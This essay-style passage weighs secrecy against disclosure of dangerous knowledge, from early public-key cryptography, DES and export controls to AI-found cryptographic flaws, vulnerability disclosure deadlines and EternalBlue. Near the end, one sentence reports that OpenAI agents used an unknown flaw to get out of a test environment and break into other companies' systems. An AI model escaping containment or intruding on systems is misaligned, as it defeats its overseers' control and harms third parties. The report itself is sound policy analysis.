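James Ellis of GCHQ worked out in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but didn't know how to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a method that used prime numbers. Early in 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another, which lets two people agree on a key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say. GCHQ told the NSA but made little use of the ideas, partly because computers were still too slow.

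Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in November 1976, along with essentially the same method as Williamson's. The following spring, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA. None of them knew about the British work. Outsiders took more than six years to match Ellis, but less than four to match Cocks and less than three to match Williamson. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had also begun working toward public-key encryption on his own in 1974.

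GCHQ still kept its work secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. For the previous 20 years, the secrecy had protected only the fact that GCHQ had been first. Ellis once told Diffie, "You did more with it than we did", according to *Lessons from Suppressing Research*.

### A secret that lasted 16 years

The NSA had more success in hiding a way to break codes. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher that banks and other civilian users could share. IBM designed one with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it in 1976 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Outsiders were suspicious because the key was only 56 bits long, although an earlier IBM cipher had used 128, and because nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the tables central to the cipher. Many suspected that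 the NSA had hidden a weakness in those tables.

In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published *differential cryptanalysis*. An attacker using it encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and works out the key from how the results differ. The method broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained why. The designers had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After talking to the NSA, they kept it secret because it could break many ciphers, and disclosing it would have reduced some of the United States' lead in codebreaking.

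This secret probably lasted longer because fewer people were looking for it, though that is only a guess based on very few examples. Few people outside the agencies worked on attacking ciphers in the 1970s, whereas anyone who thought about computer networks could see that strangers would need a way to share keys.

While the attack was secret, designers elsewhere unknowingly built ciphers that were weak against it. One was FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987. Such weaknesses may have been an opportunity for the NSA, but the ciphers' users had no warning of them.

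The critics of DES were wrong about its tables but right that its key was too short, which they could judge because the key's length was public. Diffie and Hellman argued in the 1970s that a rich organization could build a machine to try every 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000, and it found a key in under three days.

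### Asking researchers to hold back

The NSA also tried to influence what academics published. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that publishing work on encryption might break arms export law. That October, Hellman presented his students' results at a conference himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. The next year the government placed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then lifted them after protests.

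The NSA then called for a dialogue. The American Council on Education set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA. The agency could ask them to leave material out but could not require it. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* concludes that this failed even to slow the research.

Breit's committee had succeeded in 1940 with no more legal power, because the war had made physicists willing to cooperate. The cryptographers worked in peacetime, had colleagues publishing abroad, and thought businesses needed their work. They also had reason to doubt that the NSA was a neutral judge, since its job included reading other people's messages.

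*Lessons from Suppressing Research* argues that the NSA "won by losing", because civilian encryption ended up protecting the country too. In the 1990s, for example, criminals copied the identities of other people's cell phones, largely so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls. Phone companies stopped this by using cryptography to check each phone's identity.

The blog post's author also regretted having kept one of his own discoveries secret. Around 1990 he found a way to corrupt the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. He told only trusted colleagues and an emergency response team, but attackers eventually used the method. He concluded that his silence had mainly delayed defenses against it.

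### Export licenses, Clipper and PGP

American law treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes, so a company needed a license to sell it abroad. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everybody else. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 3 × 10^26 times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computer time to decrypt a message from the 40-bit version in eight days.

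In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it when police had legal authority for a wiretap. Each call would carry a block of data identifying the chip, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

The following year Matt Blaze, who later exposed the weakness in master-key locks, found that the check was only 16 bits long. A user could try up to 65,536 false blocks until one passed, which took about 40 minutes on the device he tested. The conversation would then be strongly encrypted, and the police couldn't decrypt it. Few customers apart from the government bought Clipper phones, and buyers abroad had little reason to want a phone whose keys the US government held.

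The government also investigated a programmer, Phil Zimmermann, who in 1991 had released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge him with illegal export, then dropped the case in January 1996. The law did not restrict printed material, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into a working program.

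As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and learned that he would need a license to publish it online. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code was speech and that the license requirement was censorship. A federal judge agreed, and so did two of three appeals judges in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed the rules before it could. As in the later dispute over Fouchier's bird flu paper, the courts never gave a final answer about the rule itself.

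From January 2000, companies could export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review. Programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. By then the controls were hurting American companies without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to get it. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

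The controls had still delayed the widespread use of strong encryption. Most people use whatever their software comes with, and the rules made it expensive to build strong encryption into programs for the world market. Intelligence agencies therefore had several more years in which much of the world's traffic was weakly protected or unprotected.

### The cost 15 years later

Programmers left the weak export ciphers in web software after the law stopped requiring them, so that old foreign browsers would still work. Over time, almost everyone forgot the ciphers were there. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which let someone between a browser and a website trick both into using a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the export rules had allowed. An attacker could break such a key within half a day on about $100 worth of rented computers. Scans found that 36.7% of websites with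 browser-trusted certificates, including the NSA's public website, would accept the weak keys.

Logjam followed in May. It used a similar trick against the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976, and 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable sites used the same prime number, so an attacker could do about a week of calculations once and then break individual connections in around a minute.

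These figures are for sites that someone could have attacked, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either method widely. The export rules were not the only cause. FREAK relied on a bug that made some browsers accept a weak key they had not asked for, and website owners had been free to switch off the old ciphers for 15 years. But if the government had never demanded weak keys, the software would have had no weak option for an attacker to choose. Repairs were fast once people knew, and within weeks the share of trusted sites vulnerable to FREAK had fallen to about 6.5%.

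### What the government stood to lose

Officials had real reasons for wanting these controls. Louis Freeh, who directed the FBI for most of the 1990s, warned that encryption would cripple investigations of terrorists and drug gangs. He cited Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and kept encrypted files about a plan to blow up American airliners.

American courts began recording encryption in wiretaps in 2001, which allows a partial test of Freeh's warning. Until 2012, no jurisdiction reported that encryption had stopped investigators from reading what they intercepted. That year it happened in four wiretaps. This suggests that his fears were premature, although investigators who expect a wiretap to fail may not ask for one.

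The value of intelligence is much harder to check. One operation became public in 2020, when journalists obtained the CIA's internal history of it. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. According to the history, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from those machines. The CIA was describing its own success, but the figure gives some idea of what the agencies feared losing if their targets switched to good public encryption.

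Outsiders can't tell how much of that access the export rules preserved, or what governments did with it. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which had also set up Breit's committee in 1940, tried to get around this problem. Thirteen of its 16 members had clearances and received classified briefings. They reported that people could reasonably debate the policy without the secret details. The full committee concluded that the country would gain more than it lost from wider use of encryption. Their findings are better evidence than either side's assurances, though the public still had to trust the members' account of the briefings.

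### Weaknesses found by AI in 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do when their models found new ways to break codes. The first big results concerned codes that nobody relied on yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method that NIST was considering. HAWK was a form of *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. It had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

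The company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the government and industry, and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They explained on their website, *Hawk*, that simple repairs would leave it uncompetitive. Publication worked here because the people choosing a standard learned of the attack before anyone had used HAWK to protect anything.

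Others published attacks on little-used designs. In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reported failures, found with AI agents, in eight published constructions. In November MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, announced practical attacks on several designs that had been candidates in NIST's competitions. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world was already replacing its old codes.

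Publication also lets other people check the results. Anthropic's model took a week to find a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can test a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the key, but an improvement that exists only on paper is much harder to verify.

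In the autumn, people began to treat a lack of publications as a possible sign of secrecy, as Flerov had in 1942. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, pointed out that cryptography was absent from a list of 376 mathematical papers by OpenAI. By late November newspapers were reporting that AI companies were withholding important findings. On November 30 Anthropic published an attack that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, two weeks after showing drafts to independent cryptographers and the government. A group of 21 cryptographers judged that the attack was nowhere near practical, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

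The companies took a very different approach to weaknesses in codes already in use. On December 2 three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026), and did not name the systems. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

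Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They had told the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They would not reveal their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. They urged everyone to move to post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

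There is a good case for withholding the methods. A fix exists, but installing it everywhere will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while a presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. The fix also can't protect messages that have already been collected. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic to read later, and secrecy about the methods is the only protection left for that traffic.

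But the secret may not last that long. If another laboratory needs three years, about as long as outsiders took to match Williamson, it will have the methods by 2029. That could easily happen sooner, since two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. They have not said whether they found the same ones.

The harder choice is whether to name the affected algorithms. Naming them would show rivals where to look, but it would also show defenders what to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST had named none and that the experts who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. That left everyone else to depend on the NSA, which he said much of the field regards as a malicious actor. The NSA told operators of classified networks to remove several widely used algorithms but did not say whether any had become weaker, so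 a bank that can't replace everything at once has to guess where to start.

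## Publishing after a deadline: software vulnerabilities

People who find flaws in ordinary software have a more settled way of deciding when to publish them. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes later, after a fix or a deadline. The finder usually gives the deadline in the first message, whereas the physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 couldn't say when the papers would be published.

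### One flaw from discovery to repair

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on PHP, a free programming language. An outside firm audited it in 2024, and a developer fixing one of the firm's findings noticed signs of a separate problem with how PHP behaved when it ran out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why fixing it took so long. Nobody knew how to attack PHP through the problem, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking third-party add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure".

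On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that the problem let a stranger run programs on a web server. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24. The first two discoveries were not fully independent because, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif was using an OpenAI model in a program that OpenAI had set up.

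Developers then worked on the fix full time, and eventually around the clock. They gave it in advance to companies that distribute PHP, so that their customers could update as soon as it was published. They planned to publish on October 22, but the secrecy failed in the last two days, when the most people knew about the bugs. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) recounts what happened. Rumors spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. Then, by the foundation's account, a distributor called Chainguard released software containing the fix before everyone else, which let attackers study it. The developers published on October 21, a day early and 71 days after Calif's report.

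Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. One scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the fix. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get it. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP's developers repaired seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete October fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

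### How deadlines replaced silence

In 1988 a student's worm disabled thousands of computers, and the American government responded by funding CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, to handle reports of software flaws. CERT passed reports to the software's makers and told the public nothing until a fix was ready. Some makers took this secrecy as permission to leave flaws unfixed. In 1993 frustrated people who had found flaws started Bugtraq, an email list for full disclosure, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defines as telling the public everything about an attack immediately.

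Full disclosure got makers' attention, but it also told attackers about flaws that nobody had fixed. In 2001 a Microsoft manager, Scott Culp, called the practice "information anarchy". Finders who disliked both extremes had already begun setting deadlines. In 2000 CERT announced that it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not the maker had a fix.

Google's Project Zero adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014 and soon enforced it by publishing details of flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not yet fixed. After the companies objected, it offered up to 14 extra days to any software maker with a fix already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). A deadline only puts pressure on software makers if they believe it will be enforced, and a powerful company's security team could risk angering Microsoft when a lone researcher often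 couldn't.

### What publication does to makers and attackers

The economist Ashish Arora and three colleagues tested whether making a software flaw public speeds up its repair in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They compared when flaws became public with when fixes were released, using records from CERT and a security website. On any given day, a maker that hadn't released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. The result supports the main argument for deadlines, though finders may sometimes publish because they expect a fix soon, which would exaggerate the effect.

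Releasing a fix can also put users at risk. In an earlier study, from 2006, Arora and two colleagues found that attacks on decoy computers jumped when a software maker fixed a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Attackers probably learned from the fix where to look.

For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, then at the antivirus company Symantec, searched the records of 11 million computers for the first appearance of malicious files known to exploit particular flaws. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone published them, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with such attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before the flaws were published. Afterward, the number of attacks rose between twofold and 100,000-fold.

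Both sides of the old quarrel can cite these results. Attackers knew about the flaws for most of a year before users did, but they usually aimed at few targets, and far more people were attacked once the details were published. The later attackers presumably included many who could use a flaw but couldn't have found it. Eighteen flaws is a small sample, and the method misses any flaw that is still secret.

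### Flaws that governments keep

A deadline only works if the finder intends to tell the maker. Governments also find or buy flaws to break into other people's computers. They usually keep each flaw with an *exploit*, a program that uses it. A flaw unknown to the maker is called a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

The case for keeping such a flaw secret is weaker if other people are likely to find it. The two main estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation put the rate at 5.7% a year, while Herr, Schneier and Morris found duplicate reports for 12.7% of flaws. Once a maker repairs a flaw, nobody can find it again, so most of those duplicates probably arrived within weeks or months. The yearly rates therefore differ by more than these percentages do.

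The figures differ mainly because the two studies looked at different flaws. RAND had more than 200 exploits from a private group that wanted them to keep working, which gave it good reason to prefer flaws that are hard to find. RAND also counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed any other government that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues used more than 4,300 reports of flaws in browsers, Android phones and other popular software, where many people search the same code, often for rewards. RAND's figure is probably the better guide to a government's stockpile, though it is likely to be too low.

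The American government decides which flaws to keep through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. It works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to the NSA, which runs the process.
2. A board from about ten agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to learn of the flaw, and how valuable it is for spying.
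3. The board tries to agree and otherwise votes. If it decides to disclose the flaw, an agency tells the maker, normally within seven business days.
4. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can keep a flaw out of this process. The public also sees little of the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, without saying how many it kept.

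The best-known failure of a stockpile involved the theft of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

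On May 12 someone used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage. The same two governments attributed that attack to the Russian military.

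At RAND's rate, an outsider had only about a one in four chance of finding and publishing the flaw within five years (1 − 0.943^5). A board that considered only rediscovery could reasonably have kept the flaw secret. Theft was the bigger danger, and it also gave attackers a finished exploit, which is much more useful than knowing that a flaw exists. The NSA's warning came in time for anyone who updated promptly, since the fix was available 59 days before WannaCry. If the agency had warned Microsoft years earlier, many more computers would probably have had the fix by then.

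Since September 2021, China has required companies to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also bar people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to its American developers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not told the government promptly.

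A ministry could use early reports to protect hospitals and power plants. But researchers for the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the reports also reach organizations that work with China's main civilian spy agency. A 48-hour rule would have given a government the PHP flaw more than two months before users had a fix. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, but the hackers may simply have become more skilled. The European Union also requires makers to report flaws to the authorities quickly, but only those that attackers are already using, so its rule gives spies much less new information.

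### The flood of AI reports

Until recently, coordinated disclosure depended on flaws being hard to find. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws with almost no human help. The company gave only selected partners access to the model so they could fix important software first. From January to October 2026, the world's main public catalog of flaws gained 89,749 records, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. About 2.5% of the new records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool, so nobody knows what share AI found.

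More of the flaws are serious, too. Lbath and colleagues found that the share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, even when they compared the same sources. In software whose age they could check, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as common.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, noticed the change early. According to Willison (2026), one of them, Willy Tarreau, said that security reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and that most were correct. He was also getting duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. The kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, now warns that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Tom's Hardware reports that the kernel's developers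 now want people to report AI-found bugs publicly. They have returned to something like full disclosure because they think reporting a bug to a private mailing list doesn't keep it secret when anyone with the same tool can find it.

Not every flaw is that easy to find again. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, and the best model, GPT-5.5, found two. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheaper models on flaws that AI had found. It also supplied the right files, which an attacker would have to identify first. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that none found were in C, the language of most of the Linux kernel. Repeated scans found more flaws, especially when they used different models. The chance of rediscovery therefore varies a great deal with the software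 and with how many times people are willing to scan it.

Finding flaws has sped up much more than fixing them. Lbath and colleagues compared programs that report flaws in different ways.

| Program | How developers receive reports | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, an older automated tester | Through their normal workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Google's Big Sleep | A few selected reports | 87 | 94% |
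| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Some of the bulk reports are recent, and the programs cover different software, so the reporting method doesn't explain the whole difference. But a volunteer who receives hundreds of reports has to read them all before fixing any. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the same bottleneck. The company had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand.

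VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called Anthropic's results "a staggering failure" because only 217 of the 37,966 findings on the company's public list in November were marked as fixed. This is too harsh, since Anthropic had sent developers only about 5,100 reports, and Lbath and colleagues count 629 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, makes a better point about duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic updates the list in batches, so the rise may have been more gradual, but other people evidently found many of the flaws while they sat in the queue.

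Limiting access to Mythos gave defenders a head start of about four months. Then, in Anthropic's tests, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, produced complete working exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Four months is enough to write a difficult fix, as the PHP developers showed, but often not enough to install it. In one earlier study of companies, fixes for some programs took more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

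Attackers can now also use AI to develop exploits from published fixes more quickly. In a demonstration, the AI model Mythos Preview turned public fixes for web browsers into exploits within hours. AI agents can attack systems without instructions from an attacker. In July, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a test environment and break into other companies' systems.

So far, though, records of real attacks do not show a clear acceleration. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws added to the list within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing has been between two and five days in every year since 2022. The security company Mandiant reports that the average time from fix to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that the first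 attack came, on average, a week before the fix. But most of that fall came before 2024, when AI systems first found such flaws in real software. Attackers may not be using AI widely yet, or the attacks in which they do may be missing from the records.

### Do fixed deadlines still suit?

Organizations that set disclosure deadlines are shortening them. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, and will cut this to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and 30 days on January 3, 2028, according to Silvanovich. In January 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the company sees flaws rediscovered more often and no longer expects them to stay private for months. It also says that some serious flaws have already passed the current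 deadline without being published, and gives the developers of the affected software another 30 days. The threat of publication is weaker when the finder has more overdue flaws than it can handle.

A shorter deadline reduces the chance that an attacker finds the flaw during the private period. If other people find a third of flaws within 90 days, and find them at a steady rate, they find about 13% within 30 days. But duplicate reports come mostly from people who want the flaw fixed, so they are an imperfect measure of how many attackers have found it.

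The danger of shorter deadlines is that software makers won't meet them. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from finders and reports them to makers, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, the typical fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. If nothing else changed, a 30-day deadline would make most of those flaws public before users had a fix. Makers may take that long only because they are allowed to. Google's Chrome browser team typically fixes flaws reported by outsiders in about 40 days, and in 16 to 26 days when the report names an AI as the finder. But Chrome has a rich owner, whereas PHP's developers needed 71 days to fix a flaw they treated as an emergency. Project Zero's future deadlines would have made that flaw public before the fix, exposing most of the web.

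Silvanovich is cutting the deadline in stages because makers raised such concerns. They also worried that companies would fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Both problems seem likely for small teams. Anthropic's promise to negotiate over hard-to-fix flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, is a sensible exception, but it carries the risk that every maker will describe its own flaw as hard to fix.

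Project Zero has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a fix before it published the details. If a maker now releases a fix on day 89, users have one day to install it. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out the flaw from the fix, so the delay mainly gave people a false sense of security. Her argument is convincing for skilled attackers, and AI is making it true of less skilled ones. But a deadline for the maker doesn't speed up installation. Willis (2025) pointed out that a fix may first have to pass through other companies that use the faulty code in their own products. By Verizon's count, organizations in 2025 had completely dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

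A fixed date is still useful, because without one a difficult repair can stall for years, as PHP's did after 2024. But 30 days is more realistic for protecting users than for finishing every repair. A maker can switch off the faulty feature, and companies that filter web traffic can block known attacks while developers work on the fix. OpenAI's partners prepared such protections for PHP. Preparing them requires telling more people before publication, and the PHP secret leaked after its developers had told more people. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that under OpenAI's response plan, which is based on the case, the software's own developers decide who learns of a flaw first.

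Shorter deadlines will also cost money. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders pay more for checking reports and writing fixes than for finding more flaws. The PHP Foundation says it could not have assigned several people to the repair full time without its funding. Many projects that receive the same kind of report have no paid staff.

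## Which institutional features went with safe outcomes

A volunteer project with the same disclosure rules as PHP, but no foundation to pay its developers, might have taken far longer to repair the flaw. Openness alone doesn't explain such differences. Six other features are plausible candidates:

- an *independent investigator*, meaning a person or body outside a project who can see inside evidence and doesn't answer to the project's leaders
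- *protected reporting*, which lets people admit errors without punishment
- *able defenders*, who have the means to reduce a danger once they know about it
- a *bottleneck*, meaning a scarce material or machine that the dangerous work requires
- *narrow secrecy*, which covers little and expires
- an *independent decision-maker*, who can stop the work and doesn't depend on its success

In the table, "open" and "closed" describe what people outside the project could learn at the time. The features listed were in place before the outcome.

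| Case | Enabling knowledge | Safety information | Activity information | Features in place | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fission papers, 1940–42 | Closed | Little existed | Closed | Narrow secrecy, with no end date | Publication stopped; Germany built no working reactor |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Bottleneck | Bombs in about three years; spies copied a design |
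| Spread of nuclear weapons since 1970 | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | Bottleneck, independent investigator | Nine nuclear powers today |
| Soviet RBMK reactors, 1975–86 | Closed | Closed | Partly open | Able defenders | Chernobyl |
| American reactors before the 1979 accident | Open | Partly open | Open | Able defenders, independent decision-maker | Three Mile Island; little radiation escaped |
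| American reactors since then | Open | Shared within the industry | Open | Independent investigator, protected reporting, able defenders, independent decision-maker | No meltdown; one badly corroded reactor |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Able defenders | At least 66 deaths |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Mostly open | Partly open | Open | Able defenders | Virus escaped; officials named the likely source in about a day |
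| COVID-19 in China, first weeks | Partly open | Partly open | Mostly closed | Able defenders | Early notice, late details, pandemic |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Open after review | Partly open | Open | None in full | No known misuse |
| Encryption controls, to 2000 | Open | Partly open | Mostly closed | Able defenders | Strong encryption delayed; weak ciphers left behind |
| EternalBlue, to 2017 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Able defenders | Stolen, then used in WannaCry and NotPetya |
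| PHP flaw, 2026 | Closed until the fix | Closed until the fix | Closed until the fix | Narrow secrecy, able defenders | Fixed in 71 days; many systems may never get the fix |
| American airlines since 1976 | Open | Open, without names | Open | Independent investigator, protected reporting, able defenders | Few deaths, but 67 in one collision in 2025 |

Projects that withheld enabling knowledge had both good and bad outcomes. Withholding safety information has a worse record. Hiding a known hazard from the people running the equipment did not make anyone safer in any of these cases. Oak Ridge became safer only after a colonel let Feynman explain neutrons to its staff.

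### Investigators and decision-makers

Kemeny's commission had the reactor maker's internal memos, so it could explain how the warnings before Three Mile Island had failed. The IAEA's advisers were also independent, but their independence was of little use in 1986 because they had only the Soviet delegation's account of Chernobyl, and they accepted a misleading explanation.

Even an investigator with legal powers may fail to change anything. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents, but it can only make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB had long wanted more aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. *On The NTSB Final Report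 on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports a simulation in which such equipment alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The real crew got about 20 seconds' warning and would have had to look at a cockpit display to locate the helicopter.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the FAA had "rejected, sidelined or just plain ignored" the NTSB's recommendations after earlier collisions, according to FedScoop. She also said the NTSB had been denied access to some reports and that many people were afraid to talk to its investigators. Investigators may therefore have less access in practice than they are formally entitled to.

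The Soviet ministry that both designed reactors and supervised their safety is the clearest example of a decision-maker with a conflict of interest. The FAA has a milder conflict, since it both directs air traffic and judges whether its own routes are safe.

Independence did not help much before Three Mile Island. The NRC had no stake in selling reactors, yet it didn't pass on the warning about operators misreading the gauge. Breit's committee included uranium researchers, but it still stopped dangerous papers, partly because its members recognized what they were reading. Independence removes one motive for ignoring bad news, but an institution also needs the knowledge and time to understand it.

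### Reporting errors without punishment

American aviation's large system for protected reporting began after a crash. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Dulles Airport, outside Washington. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the United flight was a *precursor*, a smaller event that shows the fault behind a later accident.

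The FAA wanted to hear about such mistakes, but pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that punishes them. The FAA therefore pays NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

The FAA can't use the report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record it. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the person or suspend their license if four conditions hold:

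- The violation was not deliberate.
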